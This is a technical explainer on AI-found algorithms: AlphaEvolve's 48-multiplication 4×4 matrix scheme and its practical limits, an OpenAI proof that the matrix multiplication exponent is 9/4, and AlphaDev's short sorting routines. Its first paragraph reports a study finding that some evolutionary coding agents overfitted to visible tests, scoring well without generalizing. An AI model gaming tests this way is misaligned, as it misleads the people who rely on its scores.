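However, a higher score does not always mean the system has found a new algorithm. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 121 runs of four open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, the best program was typically only six generations from the starting one, and most of the 100 steps in a run did not lead to it. On programming contest problems, rescoring the programs with hidden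 tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems.

### A program that searches for schemes

AlphaEvolve did not write the 48-multiplication scheme itself. It improved a program that searches for schemes numerically, and that program found the scheme.

A 48-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 matrices is a sum of 48 rank-one tensors. Each tensor comes from three lists of 16 numbers, so there are 2,304 numbers to find, and the sum has to match the multiplication tensor in all 4,096 positions. The starting program used a standard approach, which was to fill the lists with random numbers, measure the total squared error, and repeatedly adjust every number in the direction that reduced the error. This kind of search can get stuck before the error reaches zero, or end with only an approximate scheme.

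AlphaEvolve rewrote much of this program in 15 successive edits. It added a penalty for very large numbers and another that grows during the run and pulls each number toward a whole or half number. It also added random noise that fades during the run, which helps the search leave dead ends early on, and changed the optimizer, the starting values and the ranges of various settings. The starting program already allowed complex numbers, so AlphaEvolve did not introduce them. AlphaTensor could not have found a scheme with complex coefficients because it chose its coefficients from a small set of whole numbers.

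The evaluator scored each candidate program by running it on several matrix sizes, with several random starts for each. It recorded the lowest number of multiplications reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. New record lows are rare, so the fraction gave AlphaEvolve something to improve between them. For example, a program that reaches 49 multiplications on half of its starts is more promising than one that reaches 49 only once.

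The evaluator also rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number so that the schemes were exact. As with AlphaTensor, an exact sum proves that the scheme works for all matrices. A bug in the evolved program could not make a wrong scheme pass this check, so the overfitting that Pelleriti and colleagues found is not a concern here.

### Records at 14 sizes

Novikov and colleagues reported improvements on 14 matrix sizes, including these:

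| Matrices | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |

AlphaEvolve found the 4-by-4 scheme from a simple starting program, but for some other sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to that program. One of the 14 records follows directly from the 4-by-4 scheme. A 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 matrices side by side, so multiplying a 4×4 matrix by it takes 2 × 48 = 96 multiplications, down from 98. For 3-by-3 matrices AlphaEvolve did not beat the long-standing record of 23. For 5-by-5 matrices it tied the record of 93, which a flip-graph search had set earlier in 2025 without a language model.

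Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves 2%. The saving grows when the scheme is applied recursively, because the exponent in the multiplication count falls from log 49 / log 4 = 2.807 to log 48 / log 4 = 2.792. For matrices of side 1,024, five levels of recursion take about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million, a saving of 10%.

Of the other 13 new schemes, only those for multiplying 3×4 by 4×6 matrices (2.798) and 3×4 by 4×7 matrices (2.805) have a lower exponent than Strassen's. Neither these two nor the 4×4 scheme has the lowest exponent known for a small scheme. A 2013 scheme by Alexey Smirnov multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications, which gives an exponent of 2.774.

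### An earlier scheme and a version without complex numbers

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find a 48-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 complex matrices. (Some older methods also use fewer than 49 but cannot be applied recursively.) However, Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result, also with 48 multiplications, half a year earlier, in the November 2024 paper *Finding complex-valued solutions to the Brent equations*. The Brent equations are the 4,096 conditions described above, one for each position in the tensor. Kaporin used symmetries to reduce the number of unknowns and then minimized the squared error with a hand-designed numerical method.

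The two schemes are different, and AlphaEvolve's turned out to be more useful. Neural networks use real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. For real matrices, Strassen's 49 real multiplications were therefore better than 48 complex ones. In June 2025, a month after the announcement, the French researchers Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme, as they describe in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2026).

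Their method rests on an identity that holds for any invertible matrices U, V and W:

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W.

A program can transform A and B, multiply the transformed matrices with the 48-multiplication scheme, and then undo the transformation on the result. Since U, V and W are fixed, these extra steps only change the scheme's coefficients, and the number of multiplications stays at 48. The researchers looked for U, V and W that would make every coefficient a fraction. The scheme is so symmetric that all 48 products can be generated from two of them. This reduced the problem to making those two products and four of the scheme's symmetries free of complex numbers. The U, V and W they found contain only 0, 1, −1, i and −i.

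The new scheme works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. This excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme is still the record. The same approach removed the complex numbers from the 63-multiplication scheme for 3×4 by 4×7 matrices. It can't do so for Kaporin's scheme. Dumas and colleagues report that Yoav Moran, Oded Schwartz and Shuncheng Yuan found in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) that every version of that scheme uses complex numbers.

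### Counting the additions

The first version without complex numbers needed 315 other operations (additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants) besides its 48 multiplications. By October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues had reduced this to 204 (200 additions or subtractions and 4 halvings) in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026). The best comparable version of Strassen's method for 4-by-4 matrices uses 49 multiplications and 156 other operations, and the ordinary method uses 64 multiplications and 48 additions.

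These figures give the total number of operations when each fast scheme is applied recursively all the way down to single numbers:

| Side of matrix | Ordinary | Strassen, 49 + 156 | New scheme, 48 + 204 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 205 | 252 |
| 1,024 | 2.15 billion | 1.61 billion | 1.87 billion |
| 65,536 | 563 trillion | 190 trillion | 208 trillion |

For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, the new scheme uses 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's but 16% more operations in total. Because its exponent is lower, it uses fewer total operations than Strassen's once the matrices have more than about 24 million rows.

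Both methods can save additions by re-encoding the matrices once at the start and decoding the result at the end. With the best versions of this kind, the new scheme begins to need fewer operations than Strassen's at a side length somewhere between 16,384 and 65,536, which is within the range of real computations. Dumas and colleagues do not claim any measured improvement in running time and leave experiments on real hardware to future work.

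### Why GPU libraries rarely use such schemes

A GPU program would apply a scheme like this only once, on a 4-by-4 grid of large blocks, as in AlphaTensor's speed tests. Even then, the memory-bound additions can take more time than the scheme saves on multiplications.

A B200 performs about 2,000 trillion operations and moves about 8 trillion bytes per second. If two matrices of side 8,192 with 2-byte numbers are each split into a 4 by 4 grid, each block has side 2,048. Multiplying two blocks takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 8.6 microseconds at the peak rate. Adding two blocks requires reading both and writing the result, which moves 25 megabytes and takes about 3.1 microseconds. Avoiding one block product therefore saves less time than three block additions take. The new scheme uses 16 fewer products than the ordinary method, which saves 137 microseconds, but its 204 other operations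 would take about 640 microseconds.

By the same estimate, the scheme would break even with the ordinary method at a side length of about 38,000, and with Strassen's at about 144,000. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every addition goes through main memory. The cache can hold some blocks, and operator fusion can combine many of the additions with each other or with the products. But someone has to write the fused kernels, and the program also needs memory for the intermediate blocks. Dumas and colleagues say that an efficient implementation still has to solve problems with temporary memory and cache use.

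Another obstacle is rounding error. In Strassen's method, the top-right entry of the result is

c₂ = a₁(b₂ − b₄) + (a₁ + a₂)b₄.

Suppose a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, b₂ = 1.234 and b₄ = 1,000, and the computer keeps four significant digits. The right answer is 1.234, and the ordinary method gets it exactly. Strassen's method first computes 1.234 − 1,000 = −998.766, which rounds to −998.8. Adding 1,000 then gives 1.2, because the rounding lost the last two digits of 1.234.

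Schemes with the same number of multiplications can suffer from this to different degrees. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, found a 48-multiplication variant that was more accurate on random matrices than earlier fast schemes. How its theoretical error bound compares with that of Strassen's method depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices. If the measure is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the bound on the variant's largest error grows as n^2.34, compared with n^2.77 for Strassen's method. If it is the largest entry, Strassen's bound is slightly better, at n^3.59 compared with n^3.61. The extra accuracy also requires more additions, and the best known program for the variant has 262 operations besides the multiplications instead of 204.

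The low-precision formats used in training make this harder. The first product in the 2025 version without complex numbers requires adding or subtracting all 16 entries of the first matrix. If the entries are 8-bit numbers, the result often won't fit in 8 bits without losing information. The program could use 16-bit numbers for the products instead, but chips multiply those at about half the speed, so 48 products would take about as long as 96 8-bit products, and the ordinary method needs only 64.

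The chips are also built for the ordinary method. A Tensor Core adds its products to a running total in the same instruction that multiplies them, so the ordinary method's additions take no extra time. The additions in a Strassen-type scheme have to run separately on the slower general-purpose cores.

AlphaTensor's speedup on a V100 shows that these obstacles do not always prevent a gain, although that test did not use the Tensor Cores. Even where they don't, going from 49 block products to 48 could make a program at most about 2% faster. AlphaTensor's tuned schemes gained more than that over Strassen's method just by using additions that were easier to fuse.

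## The exponent of matrix multiplication settled at 9/4

Going from 49 multiplications to 48 gains little on a chip, but in theory the saving grows without limit as the matrices get larger, because every level of recursion multiplies it. Theorists therefore compare methods by their exponents and ask how low the exponent can go. That limit is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω (omega). It is the smallest number such that, for every power τ above it, some algorithm multiplies two n-by-n matrices with at most C × n^τ arithmetic operations, where C is a constant that does not depend on n. The definition puts no limit on the size of C, so an algorithm with a low exponent can still be too slow to use in practice.

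The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, so ω is at least 2. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models proved that it is 9/4.

### From 2.81 to 2.371

Each new algorithm puts an upper bound on ω. These were some of the main steps:

| Year | Upper bound on ω | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen |
| 1986 | 2.48 | Strassen |
| 1987 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
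| 2020 | 2.372860 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| 2023 | 2.371866 | Duan, Wu and Zhou |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues |

The bounds from 1986 onward all rely on Strassen's laser method. It starts from a tensor that takes few multiplications to compute but is not a matrix product. Since 1987, that tensor has been one designed by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. A large power of it breaks up into many blocks that are matrix products, but some of them share entries. Setting some variables to zero removes blocks until the rest no longer overlap. Keeping more blocks gives a lower bound because the same number of operations then does more matrix multiplication.

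The 2023 improvement came from noticing that earlier analyses had discarded too many blocks. Nobody uses the resulting algorithms. "We never run the method. We analyze it," Renfei Zhou, who worked on several of these records, told Quanta Magazine for *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal*.

### Tuning the laser method with AlphaEvolve

The modern laser method has many free parameters, mainly the proportions of differently shaped blocks to keep at each level of the recursion. Alman and colleagues proved that any choice of parameters satisfying certain constraints gives a valid upper bound on ω, so finding a better bound becomes a numerical optimization problem.

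The previous record used three levels of recursion and about 25,000 adjustable numbers. A fourth level allows better bounds but raises the count to about 7 million, too many for the earlier software. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues rewrote the calculation to run in parallel on a GPU (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in the direction that lowers the bound.

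AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimization program. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU, and its score was the bound it reached. Each version started from the best solution its parent version had found.

The bound fell by 0.000162, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The team's own optimizer accounted for 0.000097 of this and AlphaEvolve for the other 0.000065, or 40%. Some of AlphaEvolve's share may have come just from running the optimization longer, since every program resumed where its parent had stopped.

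Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds results, and a rounding error could make a bound look better than it is. The team therefore converted the solution to fractions and recomputed everything exactly. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the constraints harder to satisfy.

If constant factors stayed the same, the lower exponent would save about 0.16% of the operations needed to multiply 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. Dupont and colleagues expected larger improvements to need new mathematical ideas.

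### A new method from polynomials

Those ideas came within weeks. A preprint from OpenAI dated September 24 proved that ω is below 2.258 for matrices of complex numbers. A second, dated October 2, lowered the bound to 9/4. OpenAI released the second proof on October 6 in a collection of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that computing each result cost $100 to $1,000 on average.

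The new proof starts from polynomial multiplication instead of Coppersmith and Winograd's tensor and uses Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, which compares computational problems through numerical measures of their difficulty. Bounding every such measure for matrix multiplication bounds ω without the need to write down an algorithm. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the techniques in OpenAI's release, the argument takes 13 pages and gives "no competitive finite matrix size", meaning that it doesn't identify a size at which a new scheme is faster than existing methods.

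Several researchers soon re-proved the result. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it from complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, including arithmetic modulo 2. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) did the same with a tool based on Coppersmith and Winograd's work instead of the asymptotic spectrum. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Rafael Pass gave explicit algorithms.

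Amanov and colleagues also apply the method to rectangular matrices, showing that multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes only slightly more than n⁴ operations. The product has n⁴ entries, so this is close to the minimum.

Work on the laser method had lowered the bound by less than 0.005 between 1987 and August 2026. OpenAI's October proof lowered it by 0.121, about 750 times as much as the AlphaEvolve paper. More tuning of the laser method could not have produced this improvement, because François Le Gall and two collaborators had proved in 2015 that the method cannot get below 2.3078 with Coppersmith and Winograd's tensor. AlphaEvolve could improve the search for good proportions, but every program it wrote still searched for solutions to the same optimization problem. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam proved that the polynomial method also has a limit, since no combination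 of its ingredients can give a bound below 9/4.

### Pass's explicit construction

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, builds a recursive scheme like Strassen's that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r multiplications. A large enough v brings the exponent, log r / log v, as close to 9/4 as desired.

The construction trades matrix size for polynomial length, because multiplying long polynomials takes relatively few multiplications. If one polynomial has a coefficients and the other has b, the ordinary method takes ab multiplications. The product has only a + b − 1 coefficients, so a program can instead evaluate both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiply the two values at each point, and work out the coefficients from the results. This takes a + b − 1 multiplications, not counting those by fixed numbers.

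The basic step computes several products that share a factor. Let A, P₁, P₂ and so on up to P₆ be polynomials in z with two coefficients each. To find the six products AP₁ to AP₆, first form five polynomials with three coefficients each:

E₁ = P₁ − zP₂, E₂ = P₂ − zP₃, …, E₅ = P₅ − zP₆.

Multiply each by A, then shift the results and add them up. Everything in the middle cancels:

AE₁ + zAE₂ + z²AE₃ + z³AE₄ + z⁴AE₅ = AP₁ − z⁵AP₆.

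AP₁ contains only powers of z from 0 to 2, and the other term starts at z⁵, so the program can read off AP₁. Subtracting AE₁ from AP₁ leaves zAP₂, and dividing by z gives AP₂. Repeating this step gives the remaining products one by one.

So far this is a loss. Each of the five products AE₁ to AE₅ takes four multiplications, 20 in total, while computing AP₁ to AP₆ separately takes 6 × 3 = 18. But powers 3 and 4 in the sum are empty, and Pass uses them for part of a seventh product. Let Q be a polynomial with three coefficients. Multiply them by a very small number ε and add one to the last coefficient of each of E₁, E₂ and E₃. The sum now also contains εz²AQ:

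| Powers of z | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents | AP₁ | ε × the two middle coefficients of AQ | −AP₆ |

Dividing the middle part by ε gives two coefficients of AQ exactly. Computing them separately would take three multiplications, so the 20 multiplications now do what would otherwise take 21. The additions leave small errors, all multiples of ε, in the other six products. A standard technique from 1980 removes these errors without affecting the final exponent.

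In general, c products yield c + 2 outputs, of which c + 1 are complete and one is partial. Pass then increases this small gain in four stages:

1. Use polynomials in many variables and apply the trick in each. With two variables, c² products yield (c + 2)² outputs, and with 2d variables the ratio of outputs to products is (1 + 2/c)^2d. Half of the variables use a mirrored version that swaps complete and partial outputs. Pass keeps only the outputs that are complete in exactly half of the variables, which costs a factor of at most d + 1.
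2. Remove the requirement that all products share the factor A. Pass treats the different left factors as values of a single polynomial at different points, which costs less than a factor of 2.
3. Use the gain to shrink the matrices. The polynomials have matrices as coefficients, and the first two stages reduce the number of columns in those matrices. Exchanging the roles of the two inputs and the output gives versions that reduce the other dimensions.
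4. Repeat. Each round makes the matrices smaller and the polynomials longer. Once the matrices have reached a fixed size, multiply the polynomials by the cheap method.

The price of each round is the longer polynomials. In the sum above, AP₁ and the gap together take up about three times the length of an input polynomial. The c encoded polynomials share this out, so each grows by a factor of about 1 + 3/(c − 1). For large d, each additional round lets the scheme handle matrices whose side is larger by a factor of about (1 + 2/c)^4d, and raises the number of multiplications by a factor of about (1 + 3/(c − 1))^6d. Dividing the logarithms gives the exponent:

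(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the laser method's record, and with c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

### Proof that nothing does better

On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint proving that ω is at least 9/4. Such a proof has to rule out every possible faster algorithm. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's bound of about 2.5n², showed only that the number of multiplications is at least a constant times n², which left open whether ω is above 2. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) called having any lower bound above 2 an even bigger shock than the answer itself.

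Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The argument concerns tensor networks, which are collections of small arrays that share indices. Evaluating a network means multiplying entries from the arrays and summing over the shared indices. In matrix multiplication, for example, each entry of the result is a sum over an index that the two input matrices share. The networks in the proof check whether all the words in a list are different, and each array involves at most three bits.

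The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some algorithm beats the exponent 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. That algorithm would make it possible to compress these networks into cheaper ones that perform the same check.
3. Repeating the compression would keep lowering the cost.
4. But the cost per input bit cannot fall below a fixed power of the word length, even if a network checks many lists at once and shares work between them. OpenAI proved this separately.
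5. Enough rounds of compression would break that limit, so the algorithm cannot exist.

The number 9/4 comes from the geometry of the compression. The proof assigns each tensor a value that behaves like a distance between the locations of its shared indices. For matrix multiplication, the three shared indices form a triangle. The critical case, a tripod with three equal arms, gives a ratio of exactly 9/4.

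OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean theorem states that the exponent is 9/4 over every field, counting additions, subtractions and multiplications. It leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. The proof and the files it depends on total 257,771 lines. On December 5, the verification site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, and two independent checking programs accepted it.

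The step about lists is significant in its own right. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that it also applies to ordinary logic circuits, where the number of gates needed to check a list for repeats must grow faster than the length of the list in bits. Researchers had long been unable to prove such a bound.

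### Why this does not speed up training

Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent seems to promise enormous savings. This table compares n³ with n^ω-type costs at a side of 16,384, which is large for a matrix in a language model:

| Method | Exponent | n³ divided by n to that exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen | 2.807 | 6.5 |
| 48-multiplication scheme | 2.792 | 7.5 |
| Laser method, August 2026 | 2.371 | about 450 |
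| Polynomial method | 2.25 | about 1,450 |

The first two figures are real savings in multiplications if a program applies the scheme recursively down to single numbers. The other two leave out the constant factor. If an algorithm takes C × n^2.25 operations, a C of 1,450 cancels its whole advantage at this size. With a C of one million, it would overtake the ordinary method only at a side of 100 million. One matrix of that size, with 2-byte numbers, would fill 20 petabytes, the combined memory of 250,000 A100s.

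Pass calls the explicit algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. The paper gives no figure for them, but the inequalities in the proof indicate their scale. The scheme can beat even Strassen's exponent only if v is larger than 10²⁰⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Pass was not trying to make v small, and a construction that needs a much smaller v may exist. It would still face the extra additions, memory traffic and rounding errors that already keep Strassen's method out of most GPU libraries.

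The lower bound has little effect on practical work either. OpenAI's preprint proves that, for every n ≥ 2, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used. The Lean proof does not cover this bound. For n = 16,384, the bound is about 1.5 billion, compared with 4.4 trillion for the ordinary method, so it does not rule out an improvement by a factor of nearly 3,000.

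For 4-by-4 matrices, the bound is 4^(9/4)/2 = 11.3, which allows as few as 12 multiplications. The exponent gives a stronger limit for recursive schemes such as Strassen's. A recursive 4-by-4 scheme with 22 multiplications would have an exponent of log 22 / log 4 = 2.23, below the minimum of 9/4, so at least 23 are needed. The best known scheme uses 48. Bläser's older bound is stronger than n^(9/4)/2 until the matrices have roughly 600 rows, but for 4-by-4 matrices it is also below 48.

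The smallest possible number of multiplications is therefore still unknown for matrices that are 3-by-3 or larger. A 4-by-4 scheme with 40 multiplications, for example, would not contradict the new theorem. These small cases matter for real programs, where only one or two levels of recursion are practical.

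## AlphaDev and short sorting routines

Small cases matter in sorting too, because programs sort a long list by breaking it into short ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searches for faster code for sorting lists of three, four or five items. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and the routines it found, which are now in a widely used C++ library.

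### Short lists inside long ones

Many library sort functions use a version of quicksort, which picks one item as the pivot, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then does the same with each side. Once a piece has only a few items, quicksort's bookkeeping takes longer than the sorting itself, so the library switches to simpler methods, including dedicated routines for exactly three, four or five items. It also uses the three-item routine to choose a pivot, by taking the middle value of three sampled items. Sorting one long list can call these routines thousands of times.

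A compiler translates a program into assembly instructions, the elementary steps that a processor runs. Three kinds matter here. A move copies a value between memory and a register, or between two registers. A compare records which of two values is smaller. A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison had a certain result.

Ordinary code for "if a is greater than b, swap them" uses a branch, which jumps over the swap when the items are already in order. Processors start later instructions before they finish earlier ones, so at a branch they must predict which way the program will go. When the items are in random order, the prediction is often wrong and the processor discards the work it started. Code that uses conditional moves instead runs the same instructions every time, so the processor has no branch to predict.

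A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps, which suits branch-free code. For three items, it orders the second and third, then the first and third, then the first and second. Each step takes four instructions: a move, a compare and two conditional moves. Loading and storing the items takes six more, for a total of 18. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that quicksort is significantly faster when branch-free networks like this one sort its short pieces.

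### Building a routine one instruction at a time

Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev plays a single-player game using a neural network and tree search based on AlphaZero. The game starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction. The network's input is the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program runs on a set of test lists.

A finished game in AlphaTensor always gives a correct scheme, but most sequences of instructions don't sort their input, so AlphaDev's reward covers both correctness and speed. The correctness part measures how much of the program's output on the test lists is correct. The speed part either penalizes each extra instruction or times the program on real processors.

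Timing every candidate would have been too slow, so part of the network learned to predict the running time, and AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of its programs. For each program it timed, the team collected 1,000 measurements across ten machines and used the fifth percentile, since interference from other work usually makes a program look slower. Training took at most two days per task, using up to 16 TPU cores for learning and up to 512 copies of the player.

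The correctness test is exhaustive. These routines only copy and compare items, so their behavior depends only on the items' relative order. Counting ties, three items can be ordered in 13 ways, four in 75 and five in 541. A program that correctly sorts every ordering for a given length will sort every list of that length.

The number of orders reaches 545,835 for eight items. A sorting network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list, so an eight-item network can be checked with only 256 lists. This shortcut can fail for assembly code, where a conditional move may use a comparison of unrelated values. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They proved that the shortcut works if the conditional moves obey certain restrictions, and used it to find shorter routines for six, seven and eight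 items.

AlphaDev's fixed-length routines use 17 instructions to sort three items, compared with 18 in the existing routine, and 42 to sort five, compared with 46. For four items, its routine matches the existing 28. AlphaDev also produced routines that accept any length up to a maximum. The one for up to four items sorts the first three and then inserts the fourth, while the human version has a separate sorting network for each length.

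When AlphaDev minimized the length of these variable routines, it nearly halved the number of instructions in the ones that sort up to four and up to five items. However, the routines contain branches, and a shorter program was often no faster. When AlphaDev minimized measured time instead, its routines ran 1.04x to 1.06x as fast as the human-written ones, which called branch-free sorting networks.

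### The instruction AlphaDev removed

*Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023), by the C library author Justine, contains a working version of the three-item routine with the unnecessary instruction marked. Below, a, b and c are the items in their original order, and P, Q, R and T are registers. "If less" refers to the most recent comparison.

| Line | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
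| 1–3 | Load the items into P, Q and R | P = a, Q = b, R = c |
| 4 | Copy Q to T | T = b |
| 5 | Compare R with Q | |
| 6 | If less, copy R to T | T = smaller of b and c |
| 7 | If less, copy Q to R | R = larger of b and c |
| 8 | Copy P to Q | Q = a |
| 9 | Compare R with P | |
| 10 | If less, copy R to Q | Q = smaller of a and R |
| 11 | If less, copy P to R | R = largest item |
| **12** | **Copy Q to P (removed)** | **P = Q** |
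| 13 | Compare Q with T | |
| 14 | If not less, copy T to P | P = smallest item |
| 15 | If less, copy T to Q | Q = middle item |
| 16–18 | Store P, Q and R | Sorted list |

Without line 12, P still holds a when the program reaches line 13. There are then two cases:

- If Q is not less than T, line 14 overwrites P, so its old value doesn't matter.
- If Q is less than T, line 14 does nothing, and P must already hold the smallest item. At this point Q holds either a or the larger of b and c. It can't be the larger of b and c, because T is the smaller of the two and Q is less than T. So Q holds a, and line 12 would have copied a into a register that already held it.

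Mankowitz and colleagues call this the AlphaDev swap move. It works because the first step has already put two of the items in order. A compiler that looks only for redundant copies would miss it, since P and Q often hold different values at line 12.

### Timings in the C++ library

DeepMind translated AlphaDev's routines back into C++ and contributed them to libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project. The code entered the library on April 8, 2022 (Klauser, 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*), more than a year before the paper came out. The published timings are relative to the library's previous code, which used branches.

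These results are for 32-bit integers on an Intel Skylake processor. The times appear to be per item, since no processor could sort 262,144 items in 61 nanoseconds.

| Items in list | Old code (ns) | AlphaDev's routines (ns) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.86 | 2.18 | 2.2x |
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 3.4x |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.10x |
| 1,024 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 1.03x |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 1.01x |

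DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), summarizes the gains as up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for those over 250,000 items. The 70% is a reduction in time, or a speedup of about 3.3x. The largest reduction in the full results was 79%, for five floating-point numbers on an AMD Zen 2 processor.

For lists of 262,144 items, the time saved depended on the processor and the type of number:

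| Processor | 32-bit integers | 64-bit integers | Floating-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% slower |
| ARMv8 | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | no clear change | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The 1.7% matches the result for 32-bit integers on the ARM processor. The average of all nine is about 1%.

The gain shrinks on long lists because the short routines do only a small part of the work. In the Skylake results, they save about one nanosecond per item whether the list has 16 items or thousands. But the total time per item rises with the length of the list, because longer lists need more rounds of splitting and each round handles nearly every item again. As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, if the routines also ran 3.4x as fast inside the long sort, an overall saving of 1% would mean that they had originally taken only about 1.4% of the time.

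The splitting step had more room for improvement. Just before AlphaDev's code entered libc++, the LLVM contributor nilayvaish (2022) proposed *Modify std::sort*, a hand-written change to that step, and reported up to 50% better performance for sorting numbers.

### How much came from removing branches

Mankowitz and colleagues credit the gains in libc++ to both the branch-free code and the new swap move, but don't measure them separately. Their four-item results come close to separating the two effects. AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the known network for four items, and the libc++ routine is an ordinary network with five compare-and-swap steps. It still ran 2.3x to 4.1x as fast as the code it replaced, nearly as large a gain as for five items, and all of that gain came from a known branch-free method.

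Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, provide a more direct test for three items. They timed AlphaDev's routine against two simple C++ versions, one with branches and one that the compiler turned into 18 branch-free instructions. They also put each routine inside a quicksort that used it whenever three items remained:

| Three-item routine | Alone (ms) | Inside quicksort (ms) |
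|---|---|---|
| C++ with branches | 27.7 | 829 |
| Branch-free C++, 18 instructions | 6.6 | 778 |
| AlphaDev, 17 instructions | 6.7 | 787 |

Removing the branches made the routine about 4.2x as fast. AlphaDev's shorter version was no faster than the plain branch-free one. Ullrich and Hack explain that removing a move instruction may save little time because modern processors can copy between registers by relabeling them, without using an arithmetic unit. The instruction still takes up space and has to be decoded.

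Short sorting routines don't always speed up the larger sort. Justine wrote a quicksort that used translations of DeepMind's routines for pieces of two to five items and a simple loop for other pieces of up to 32. It sorted 255 megabytes per second on an Intel Core i9. When the loop handled all the short pieces, it sorted 275 megabytes per second.

The choice of baseline can also make the benefit look larger. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks as Base Cases* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) reports a 1.5x speedup on lists of 10,000 items, but those lists were already sorted, and the comparison was with classical quicksort, not with a tuned library.

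### Shorter and faster routines from other methods

Mankowitz and colleagues said that a brute-force search lasting more than three days proved that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions but contains a loop, so it may run some of them more than once. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It compares all three pairs, combines the results into a single number, and uses that number to look up each item's final position in a small table.

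Ullrich and Hack answered this objection by repeating the search. They found that 17 instructions is the minimum for a program that uses only moves, compares and conditional moves, which they presume are the types DeepMind's search used. Neri's shorter programs use other types of instruction, so the original claim is right for the restricted set but wrong for the processor's full instruction set.

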